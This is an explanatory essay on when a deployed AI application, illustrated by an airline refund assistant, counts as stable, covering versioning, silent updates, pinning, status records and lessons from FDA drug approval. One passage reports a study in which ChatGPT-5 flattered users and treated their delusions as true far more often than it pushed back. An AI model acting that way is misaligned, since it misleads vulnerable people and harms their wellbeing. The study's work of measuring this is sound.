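# When a deployed AI application should count as stable rather than experimental

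## What "stable" and "experimental" claim about an AI application

An AI application is the whole product a user meets, including a model and the instructions, settings, documents, tools and filters its maker has put around it. Most applications keep changing after release. The maker rewrites the instructions, the model's supplier releases a new version, and people start using the product for tasks nobody tested. Makers therefore use labels to tell the public how far to depend on a product. These labels have many names, such as beta, preview and general availability, but they mark two kinds of status. Experimental status is a declaration that the application's behaviour may change or fail in ways nobody has yet measured, so users should not depend on it. Stable status is a declaration that people may depend on the application for stated uses, and it needs both supporting evidence and a promise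 about future changes. Promotion is the decision to move an application from experimental to stable status.

A hypothetical airline puts a refund assistant on its website. A passenger writes that the airline cancelled her flight and asks whether she can have cash instead of a voucher. An answer that misstates her entitlement and costs her or the airline money is a serious error. The airline rents the model behind the assistant from a provider such as Google or OpenAI, and its software exchanges text with the model through an interface called an API. The provider labels the model, but the airline has to decide how to label the assistant. Much of the confusion about stability comes from assuming that the provider's label also covers the assistant.

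### The parts of an application

A rented model comes without this airline's fare rules, so the airline supplies them in documents. A search step fetches these and gives them to the model with the passenger's question. Standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, set the assistant's job and manner. Settings control things like how long the model reasons before it answers. Tools are software the model can call, in this case perhaps a booking lookup. Filters block some inputs and outputs.

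A change to any of these can alter what the passenger reads. If the model is told to keep answers short, it may leave out the one exception that applied to her. A new edition of the fare conditions may lack a page, and a stricter filter may block a question about bereavement fares because it mentions a death in the family. Defaults can also change between models. Google set the default reasoning effort to medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash, down from high for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so an airline that had never touched that setting would get less reasoning after the switch. Tools can change too. In September 2026, Google replaced its Antigravity agent, a ready-made agent that writes and runs code, with a version that renamed the tools' parameters and edited files by replacing ranges of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

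Many of these changes are invisible to users. Firebase (2026), Google's platform for app developers, advertises that a developer can add a tool or change the system prompt in an online template and have it take effect at once, without updating the app on users' phones. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, developers using Gemini 4 models have been able to change instructions and tools in the middle of a conversation since 3 December 2026, though only as a preview feature. A version number on the app or the model therefore identifies only part of what determines the answer. *Statement 35* of the Australian government's standard for its own agencies requires the checks before deployment to cover code, model, data and related components together.

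### Random variation and drift

Ask the assistant the same question twice and the wording will usually differ. Now and then the substance will differ too. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

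where the sum runs over all the candidates, and then draws one token at random. *T* is a setting, the temperature. Suppose the fare is in fact refundable, and that after the words "Your fare is" only two continuations carry any weight: "refundable", with a score of 5, and "non-refundable", with a score of 3. At T = 1 the odds are e² to 1, and the wrong word comes out about 12% of the time. At T = 0.5 they are e⁴ to 1, and it comes out less than 2% of the time.

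Lowering the temperature does not remove all variation. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up long sums. Because the hardware rounds at each step, the totals may differ in their last digits. That small difference can change which of two nearly tied candidates for the next word the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that pick. The temperature control is also going away on some models. Google deprecated it and two related sampling settings in July 2026.

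Random variation is different from drift, which is a change over time in an application's behaviour or accuracy, whether the system or its surroundings changed. With random variation, the answers differ but their underlying probabilities stay the same. Suppose the assistant gets a certain question wrong 4% of the time. If the airline asks it 50 times on Monday, it has a 13% chance of seeing no errors. If it asks another 50 times on Tuesday, it has a 32% chance of seeing three or more. A manager who saw a clean Monday and a bad Tuesday might look for a silent update (a change that affects behaviour but that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and date), even though there may not have been one. A rise in the underlying error rate from 4% to 12% would be drift, but it would take more than two such days to establish it with any confidence.

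An application can also drift when none of its parts change. If the airline changes its refund policy on 1 March and nobody replaces the documents, the assistant will give the same answers on 2 March as it did in February, but some of them will now be false. So stability can't be defined as always giving the same answer, and keeping the parts the same doesn't guarantee it.

### Three promises under one word

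When a software company calls something stable, it may be promising that the interface will not break, so customers' code will keep working. It may be promising not to replace the version without notice, or it may mean that the behaviour is good enough to depend on. A company can keep any one of these promises without making the other two.

The oldest promise of stability in software, and the easiest to check, concerns the interface, meaning the form of requests and replies. It does not cover whether the replies are true. According to Google's *API versions explained*, v1 of the Gemini API is stable: if Google makes a breaking change, it will create a new major version and retire the old one only after a reasonable period. The v1beta version carries no such assurance. Google's own software kits use v1beta by default, so a developer can unknowingly call a stable model through a beta interface.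 OpenAI's API reference, in a 2025 copy hosted by Apidog, classified changes in a model's response to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible. A snapshot is a model version with an identifier that its provider says will always refer to the same model. A refund assistant could therefore start denying valid claims after a move to a new snapshot without OpenAI counting this as a breaking change. OpenAI advised customers to pin the version and write tests for their own applications, which is sensible but leaves them responsible for checking behaviour.

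OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. For preview models the minimum is two weeks, according to the blog post *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, and OpenAI advises against using them for business-critical work unless the customer can move at short notice. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a newer version without the customer changing anything, so it carries no promise that the model will stay the same. OpenAI says in its *Changelog* that it will regularly update the snapshot behind one alias, chat-latest.

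The behaviour promise is the one the passenger cares about, but a provider such as Google is badly placed to make it because it has not seen the airline's fare conditions and does not know the consequences of a wrong answer.

### What the Gemini labels promise

Google sorts the models it offers to developers into four kinds. The definitions below follow its online model guide as of mid-October 2026.

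| Label | What the name points to | Notice in the definition | Production use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | One specific model, which "usually" does not change | None stated | Recommended for most applications |
| Preview | One preview model | At least two weeks before deprecation | Allowed, perhaps with tighter rate limits |
| Latest | The newest release of a model variation, whether stable, preview or experimental | Two weeks by email, for breaking changes | Not stated |
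| Experimental | An experimental model | None; availability may change | Typically unsuitable |

All four definitions address replacement and fitness for production in general terms. None gives an error rate or names a task at which a stable model must succeed. The word "usually" in the definition of stable allows exceptions. In July 2026 Google promised two weeks' notice before any change to the model behind the "latest" alias, but by October it promised notice only before a breaking change. The guide does not define a breaking change. If Google uses the term as OpenAI did, it could switch the alias to a model that answers refund questions differently without any warning.

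Google's record with its stable models is less reassuring than its definition. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it announced that requests for that model now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same day, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the July guide had used as its example of a stable model, to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, are due to be redirected on 15 December, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. Gemini 3 Flash, a preview model from December 2025, was still on Google's list in mid-October, after two stable models had been replaced. The label is therefore a poor guide to how long a model will last.

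The "stable" label also has different consequences across Google's own services. In May 2026 Google Cloud, which sells the models to larger businesses, defined a stable model as one that it supports for production until a retirement date, after which requests typically fail with an error. Firebase told developers that Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro had shut down on Google Cloud's Agent Platform, but that requests to them through the ordinary developer interface would go to newer models from 1 December, possibly with breaking changes.

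The trade site Firerun, in *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), prefers a shutdown to rerouting because a shutdown causes an obvious failure on the first day, whereas a rerouted request may go on returning normal-looking replies from a different model. That seems right for the refund assistant, since an error page sends the passenger to a human agent, while a fluent wrong answer may leave her without her refund. The preference could reverse for an application where an outage does more harm than a slightly different answer.

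This matters partly because developers report that newer models are not better at everything. In the forum thread *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a developer posting as Nick_D wrote that Gemini 3 Flash did worse than 2.5 Flash on his company's internal benchmarks, even after changes to the prompts. A second developer reported the same of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Neither published figures, and Google later chose a different model as the replacement. Still, their complaints illustrate how a model that is better overall can be worse for one customer's job.

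### What hangs on the label

The label most directly affects how much people rely on the application. A passenger who reads "experimental" above the answer may ring the airline before giving up a claim, but probably won't if there is no warning. The label also affects how much staff check. The airline might have staff read every answer before it goes out while the assistant is experimental, then read only a sample after promotion. Saving staff time is a large part of the reason for promoting any application, but it also removes people who were catching errors. If the assistant can also issue refunds, there is a limit to how far the airline may withdraw its staff. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) makes customers solely responsible for what an agent does and prohibits them from automatically bypassing its requests for human confirmation.

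The label can also affect what a contract allows. By default, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict preview products to evaluation and testing, and forbid commercial use and the disclosure of output to third parties. An airline that offered such a product to passengers would breach these default terms. But the terms exempt a long list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the customer uses them on the Agent Platform. Customers therefore have to check the list to know whether these restrictions apply to a preview model.

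Labelling a model stable does little to shift liability. The Gemini API terms apply to stable and experimental models alike. In them, Google describes its services as including "experimental technology", makes customers responsible for their use of the output, and tells them not to rely on it for legal or financial advice. Whether a passenger's right to a refund counts as legal advice is arguable, but a stable label clearly does not move the cost of a serious error from the airline to Google. How much liability the airline can disclaim towards its passengers depends on consumer law, and an "experimental" notice on the page may give it little protection.

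There are three rival answers to when an application should be called stable. The strictest is to freeze the version, so that "stable" applies to one tested combination of parts and no longer applies when any of them changes. Another is to approve the process of change, agreeing beforehand which changes the maker may make and what tests each must pass. The third is to accept that such products never leave beta, and to tell users so for as long as the product exists. The Gemini record is already evidence against relying on a freeze alone for anyone who rents a model. The airline can keep its own instructions and documents unchanged, but it can keep the same model only as long as Google serves it.

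## Recording which version and use the status covers

The airline needs a status record, a short document that identifies one version of its refund assistant and the uses for which the airline tested it. Suppose the airline announces that the assistant is stable and rewrites its instructions a week later. Without a record of what the airline tested, nobody can tell whether the announcement still holds. If the evidence for the recorded version leads the airline to promote it to stable, it becomes the reference version, and the airline compares later versions with it.

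The refund assistant handles 20,000 conversations a week. In the airline's early tests, 94% of its answers were correct, and the airline will not promote it unless serious errors occur in fewer than 0.5% of conversations. At that accuracy, if each conversation is one question and one answer, about 1,200 passengers a week get a wrong answer. To meet the airline's limit, fewer than 100 of those answers can be serious errors. The rest have to be comparatively harmless, such as a link to the wrong form or a needless referral to a human agent. The 94% figure doesn't distinguish serious errors from harmless ones, so the airline has to count serious errors separately.

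### The record for the refund assistant

The airline should draft the record before the main tests begin, because it defines what the airline is testing. A draft might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot dated 1 September 2026, called directly from its provider |
| System instructions | Version 14, with the hash of the file |
| Reasoning setting | Medium; the model did some reasoning before 97% of test answers |
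| Documents | Fare conditions, edition of 2 November 2026; search index built on 3 November |
| Tools | Booking lookup, version 3, read-only; the assistant cannot issue refunds |
| Filters | The provider's default filter; the airline's own filter for card numbers, version 2 |
| Intended users | Adults who booked directly with the airline |
| Permitted tasks | Saying whether a ticket qualifies for a refund and how to claim it; all else goes to a human agent |
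| Languages | English |
| Date | Configuration fixed on 1 December 2026; promotion date still blank |
| Performance | 94% of answers correct in early tests; serious errors must stay below 0.5%; 20,000 conversations a week |

Each entry should point to fixed contents. An entry such as "current fare conditions" would remain true after the airline replaced the conditions, so the record would not show the change. A hash, which is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, can identify the exact version. Altering a single comma in the instructions produces a different hash, so two people with the same hash can be confident that they have the same file, whatever its name.

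The reasoning line has two parts because the setting doesn't fully determine how much a model reasons. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put about 1.35 million questions on moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99.1% of calls, and GPT-5.6 Luna did none on 60.5%. When Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. Providers report token counts with their replies, so the airline can log how much the model reasoned during its tests. If that amount later changes while the setting stays the same, the log will show it.

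The lines about users, tasks and languages define what the status covers. They should be precise enough for staff to decide whether it covers a given conversation. This record excludes a passenger who booked through a travel agent, because the agent's own terms may govern her refund and the airline has tested no such cases. It also excludes a passenger who asks in Spanish, even if the assistant replies fluently. The assistant may still be useful to both passengers, but the airline has no basis yet for telling them they can depend on it.

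The airline can check whether the record is complete by asking an engineer who did not write it to rebuild the assistant from the record alone and run the same test questions again. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the record is missing something that matters.

### Why a model's name is not enough

The record needs to include much more than the model's name, even though a shorter record would be simpler. Several studies show why, though some of them prove less than they claim.

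Any such study has to allow for random variation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured it by repeating identical prompts 20 or 30 times at a temperature of zero. The number of different texts was 24% of the number of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model on Nicholson's own hardware. The study was small and counted any change of wording, however trivial.

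Huang sent thousands of identical prompts again after days or weeks and compared the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 97.5% of the time after four. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. The lower figure does not look like drift, because agreement was no better after three days than after two weeks, and Luna's average position on the dilemmas barely changed.

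The best-known study of change over time is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number is prime seemed to drop sharply between the two versions. Critics then pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, though neither would have done any arithmetic. The result was good evidence that GPT-4's behavior had changed, which is enough to disrupt an application that relies on it, but poor evidence that GPT-4 had lost a skill.

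The airline could easily repeat this mistake. If every ticket in its test were refundable, an assistant that promised everybody a refund would get a perfect score. The record should therefore include how many test questions had a correct answer of yes and how many had no.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played an impressionable user in 20-turn conversations that began from 14 different opening messages. GPT-5 then graded the replies for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In mid-August 2025, bad behaviour from ChatGPT-5 outweighed good by about ten to one. By early October this had reversed, with good behaviour outweighing bad by a similar order of magnitude. The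 October gap was smaller when two research assistants did the grading, with average scores of 5.05 for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad.

Fourteen conversations on each date is a small sample, and the August ones came from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench. Even so, a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-4o, compared in the same way, scored about the same on both dates. Most likely, OpenAI had changed the model. The tests used gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias for whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and this cut undesirable replies by 65–80%. If the October conversations took place after that update, it could account for much of the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues write that behaviour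 changed although the version remained the same, but only the name had remained the same. Their result is a strong argument against recording an alias, but it does not show that a fixed snapshot drifted.

A model can change while the version number in its name stays the same. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, and developers reached the new version under the name gpt-5.2-chat-latest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that GPT-5.5 Instant also kept its name when a change on 28 May made long replies less common. Four weeks later OpenAI replaced the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest. OpenAI announced all these changes, so customers could have known about them, but a status record that gave only "GPT-5.5 Instant" would have covered two different models.

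Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can behave differently in ChatGPT and through the API, even under the same name. They tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT and through the API, where they used an alias that OpenAI offered so that developers could try ChatGPT's model. Through the API it scored 12.70 for bad behaviour, against 7.40 in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help about one-fortieth as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether instructions, filters or the routing of sensitive conversations caused the gap. Whatever the cause, the airline should run its final tests through the chat window on its website, since passengers use that version.

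### Changes under a fixed identifier

An alias is meant to point to different model versions over time. It would be more worrying if behaviour changed under an identifier the provider had promised not to change, and two studies from 2026 report something like this.

Anthropic says it does not update the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind an existing model identifier. But Huang found that the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed under the same identifier. When the model could choose whether to reason, it reasoned in 59% of runs in an earlier collection and in 100% of runs later. With reasoning switched off, its tendency to favour the answer printed first also shifted by 0.091 over seven weeks, on a measure where the strongest possible tendency is 1.

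A model's answers can depend a good deal on how much it reasons. On moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned towards answering "no" by 0.91 out of a possible 1, and Huang found that reasoning reduced this lean by 0.70. Nobody knows whether the bias carries over to other yes-or-no questions, such as "Is my ticket refundable?"

The change in Sonnet 4.6 has other possible explanations. Huang sent some of the requests through a command-line program that adds its own text to each one, about 500 characters even at its minimum setting. Huang tried to separate the program's effect from the effect of time, but had only 11 matched groups of questions, and the estimate for the program ranged from −0.028 to +0.153. Anthropic may also have kept its promise exactly as worded, and the change may have been in the software that serves the model. This is a case study of one model, and it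 is a better reason to log the amount of reasoning than to distrust Anthropic.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, describes a starker change in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o from August 2024. A DeepSeek model answered questions in one of eleven styles, GPT-4o judged each answer against a standard one, and the software made the winning styles more likely in the next round. Liu measured how far the preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. Zero means no carry-over, and Liu counts anything above about 0.5 as substantial. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.176, and eight more in June with the same procedure all gave exactly zero.

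Liu concluded by elimination that a silent update was the only plausible cause, but other results in the same paper count against this. On 27 June Liu reached the same snapshot through a different service and the effect returned, at 0.986 in one test and above 1 in two others. Both earlier batches had gone through a proxy, a company that passes its customers' requests on to OpenAI. The zeros are also suspicious. The software chose styles at random, so the scores should have varied somewhat even if the judge's preferences had changed. Eight exact zeros would be expected if the judge's verdicts had stopped reaching the software. In another part of the study GPT-4o scored zero for both accuracy and concentration of preferences, and Liu discarded those results as an artefact of the data.

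A fault at the proxy or in Liu's own software therefore seems at least as likely as an update by OpenAI, though OpenAI could also have made a change and reversed it. The paper does not settle this, because Liu describes the 27 June test in one passage as a replication through the official API and writes in another that there had been no such replication. The case still shows the airline how a customer could be badly misled about a snapshot that may never have changed. For this reason, the model line in the record gives the route requests take to the model as well as the snapshot.

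### What outsiders can verify

All of these studies were done without access to providers' servers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) asked how much providers let outsiders check. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The main counts were as follows.

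| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Permits third-party benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 |
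| Lets an outsider trace a reply to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Total scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37, with an average of 16.4. All nine providers put versions in their identifiers, but only five documented an identifier that customers could pin, and that difference matters most to a customer writing a status record.

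The zero for tracing replies means that no customer can confirm from public information that the system it is using is the one the provider evaluated. For example, OpenAI published detailed safety results for models it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while developers could request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI did not say publicly which of its results, if any, came from that snapshot. Anthropic got the single point for naming what it had evaluated because it stated that it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its results for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores across several internal versions. When a reply includes a model's name, the customer must also trust the provider that the name is correct.

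This finding is about disclosure, so a provider that scored zero on a question may still have excellent internal controls. Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. One person did the scoring and a co-author then checked the evidence, so another scorer might have differed by a point on some questions. The two zeros are more reliable because the pair searched specifically for counterexamples.

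Providers could make versions easier to identify. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who notes the hash can later request the same version, but still has to trust Replicate to run it. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that the obstacle is not technical. That seems right for the model itself, but it is less clear for the provider's filters and hidden instructions, which a company may have security reasons to keep private.

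The airline cannot use a provider's safety report as evidence for its own assistant. The report may not even cover the same snapshot. The airline has to test the assembled assistant itself, and it should read the provider's terms before publishing any results. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have clauses against competing products that might extend to benchmarking. A refund assistant hardly competes with a model developer, but Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking.

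### What a customer can pin, and for how long

Pinning a model means naming a particular snapshot, instead of an alias, in every request. The airline can do this if its provider offers snapshots. It can also keep its own instructions, documents, search index, tools, filters and settings unchanged, and these make up most of the lines in the record.

The provider still controls other settings. A host may store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantisation), which can affect the answers. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed this for each model. It served OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed four-bit format, while Groq served the same model without disclosing the precision. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters that OpenAI's own API does not. A pinned snapshot can therefore behave differently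 on two hosts, or on one host before and after an unannounced change.

Aliases give the customer much less to rely on, because the model behind the name can change. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A customer's test results stopped applying at each release, even if the customer didn't notice the change.

Pinning avoids this, but only until the provider retires the snapshot. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, which leaves time to test a successor. Google rerouted Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, which left very little. If the airline needs six weeks to test a replacement, testing takes up about 12% of the life of a snapshot that lasts a year but 75% of one that lasts eight weeks, so pinning the shorter-lived snapshot is hardly worthwhile.

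Changing hosts can extend access to a retired model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. An airline that changed hosts would keep its snapshot for some months, but the new host might use different filters or precision. The airline would have to rerun at least some of its tests to show that the assistant still behaved as the record described.

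The surest way to avoid retirement is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and run it on the airline's own machines, because no provider can then withdraw or replace it. The airline would have to serve and secure the model itself, and also record the serving software and hardware. The model's text still would not be perfectly repeatable, as Nicholson found with a local Llama model.

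A pinned model also misses improvements. A customer that stayed on an August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 would not have received the changes that OpenAI made in October for people in distress. Those changes could matter even for a refund assistant, because passengers do write to airlines after a death in the family. If a provider fixes a security weakness only in newer versions, staying on the old one may be riskier than upgrading. Pinning is worthwhile when the airline uses the time it gains to test the next version rather than merely putting off that work.

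Once the provider retires the snapshot, nobody can put new questions to the reference version, so all later comparisons will depend on what the airline saved. While the snapshot is still running, the airline should store every test question with the full replies and their grades. It should collect several replies to each question, since a single one may not be typical. The record should also include the announced retirement date and the name of the person who watches for it. The stable status ends on that date unless the airline has already promoted a successor based on evidence about that successor.

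## Building evidence in stages: lessons from drug approval

Once the airline has written down what it is testing, it has to decide which tests to run first and how much to conclude from each one. Drug companies face the same problem. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, and to get it the company tests the drug on people in stages called phases. Each phase usually involves more people than the last, and a drug moves on only if its earlier results justify it. A refund assistant differs from a drug in important ways, but drug trials provide good data on how often drugs with promising early results fail later.

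### What each phase asks

The numbers below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research for patients.

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | What side effects appear in people with the disease, and how should the large trial work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
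| 3 | Does the drug benefit a specific group of patients, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | What happens in ordinary use after approval? | Several thousand | Not given | Does not apply |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives between 5.8% (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25) and 6.9% (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.30), so about 6 to 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. Passing phase 1 raises a drug's chances only to between 8 and 10%. Even after phase 2, when it has been through perhaps two years of work and tests on several hundred patients, a drug is more likely to fail than to succeed. Companies also drop drugs because they lack money or a market, so the failure rates somewhat overstate how often the drug itself is the problem.

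Early results are misleading partly because the trials are small and partly because people select the results that look best. The same error could affect the refund assistant, whose instructions are at version 14. If all fourteen versions had a true accuracy of 94% and engineers tested each on the same 200 questions, the best would score close to 97% by luck alone, assuming the versions made their mistakes independently. In practice, they would get many of the same questions wrong, so the inflation would be smaller, but an engineer who picked the top scorer and reported that score would still overstate its accuracy. Testing the chosen version on fresh questions at the next stage avoids this error.

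### One large trial or two

The FDA's guide for patients still lists adequate data from two large controlled trials as a requirement for developers to apply, but this is out of date. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would by default accept one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results in a related disease. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

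Practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan's *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. In 2024, more than two-thirds of new drugs were approved on the basis of a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). The FDA set out the new approach in June in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft issued for comment, not for use. The industry is already planning for this approach. Clinical Supply Leader's trade column of 3 December, *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, treats one trial as the standard. King & Spalding, a law firm, warns companies in *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for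 Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) that one trial may establish whether a drug works but leave safety questions that require another trial.

The argument for two trials is a simple piece of arithmetic. If a drug does nothing, a trial run to the usual standard has a 2.5% chance of favouring it anyway. Two independent trials both do so with probability 0.025², which takes the false positives from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. But someone looking at a positive result wants to know how likely it is that the drug is useless all the same, and that also depends on how many useless drugs go into trials. If a fraction π of the tested drugs work, α is the chance that a useless drug passes and *w* is the chance that a working one does, then

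share of passes that are false = (1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + πw]

With *w* = 0.9 for one trial, if one drug in ten works, 20% of the passes are false, and a second trial cuts this to 0.7%. If half the drugs work, a single trial keeps the share of false passes below 3%. Prasad and Makary argue, in effect, that π has risen because scientists now understand how a drug acts before anyone runs a large trial, so fewer ineffective drugs get that far. The FDA concedes in its draft that one trial at the usual threshold may let through too many ineffective drugs when scientists understand the disease and the drug poorly.

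An airline is in that weaker position. Nobody can tell from a language model's mechanism whether it will misread a fare condition, so the airline has no equivalent of the laboratory work that is supposed to replace the second trial. It also has less excuse for skipping a second test. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one pivotal drug trial at $30 million to $150 million, while testing a refund assistant again requires some staff time and a modest payment to the model's provider.

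But the second test has to differ from the first. The FDA notes that two identical trials share any flaw in the design, and that two different ones may be more persuasive. If the airline's answer key is wrong about bereavement fares, running the same questions again will mark the same wrong answers as correct. A better second test would use questions and answers that other people wrote, or involve live passengers.

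### Safety problems after approval

Drugs that pass every trial phase can still turn out to have safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Seventy-one of them (32%) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or an FDA safety communication. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval. These problems emerge late mainly because trials of a few thousand people miss rare harms.

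Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most cases doctors could still prescribe the drug but had to be more careful about how or to whom. The airline should likewise expect that a stable assistant will usually keep its status but that the conditions on its use may change. It needs an easy way to add a warning or remove a permitted task without revoking that status.

Downing and colleagues also found about 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline for a decision. This is a correlation, and harder cases may take longer to review. Still, the finding may be relevant to an airline that wants its assistant promoted before the Christmas rush.

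Such problems are found only if somebody looks for them, and follow-up is the weakest part of the drug system. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. FDA reviewers thought its safety data were too limited, and the agency approved it in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer run a further safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was meant to evaluate, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug had possibly or probably caused. Hilzenrath also found, in the agency's data, that hundreds of required studies were behind schedule.

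More legal power does not seem to have solved this. A 2007 law let the FDA order such studies. But according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time to the first safety action, although some actions came sooner.

### Accelerated approval as a provisional status

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the HIV epidemic, so that drugs for serious conditions with few treatments could reach patients before trials had confirmed that they help. The company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, that the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or better. The company must also run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if that trial fails. Accelerated approval is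 a provisional status between experimental and stable, and an AI company might well want a similar status for its applications.

The choice of surrogate endpoint is critical, because an endpoint that predicts benefit may reveal nothing about harm. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report that four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, partly because the treatment itself caused deaths.

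The airline cares whether the refund assistant gets passengers the money they are owed, and only someone who checks each booking against the fare conditions can establish that. Here too there are tempting substitutes, such as the number of conversations that end without a transfer to a human agent, which the airline's software records automatically. But if the assistant wrongly tells a passenger that she has no claim, she may close the window, and the count would then improve because of a serious error.

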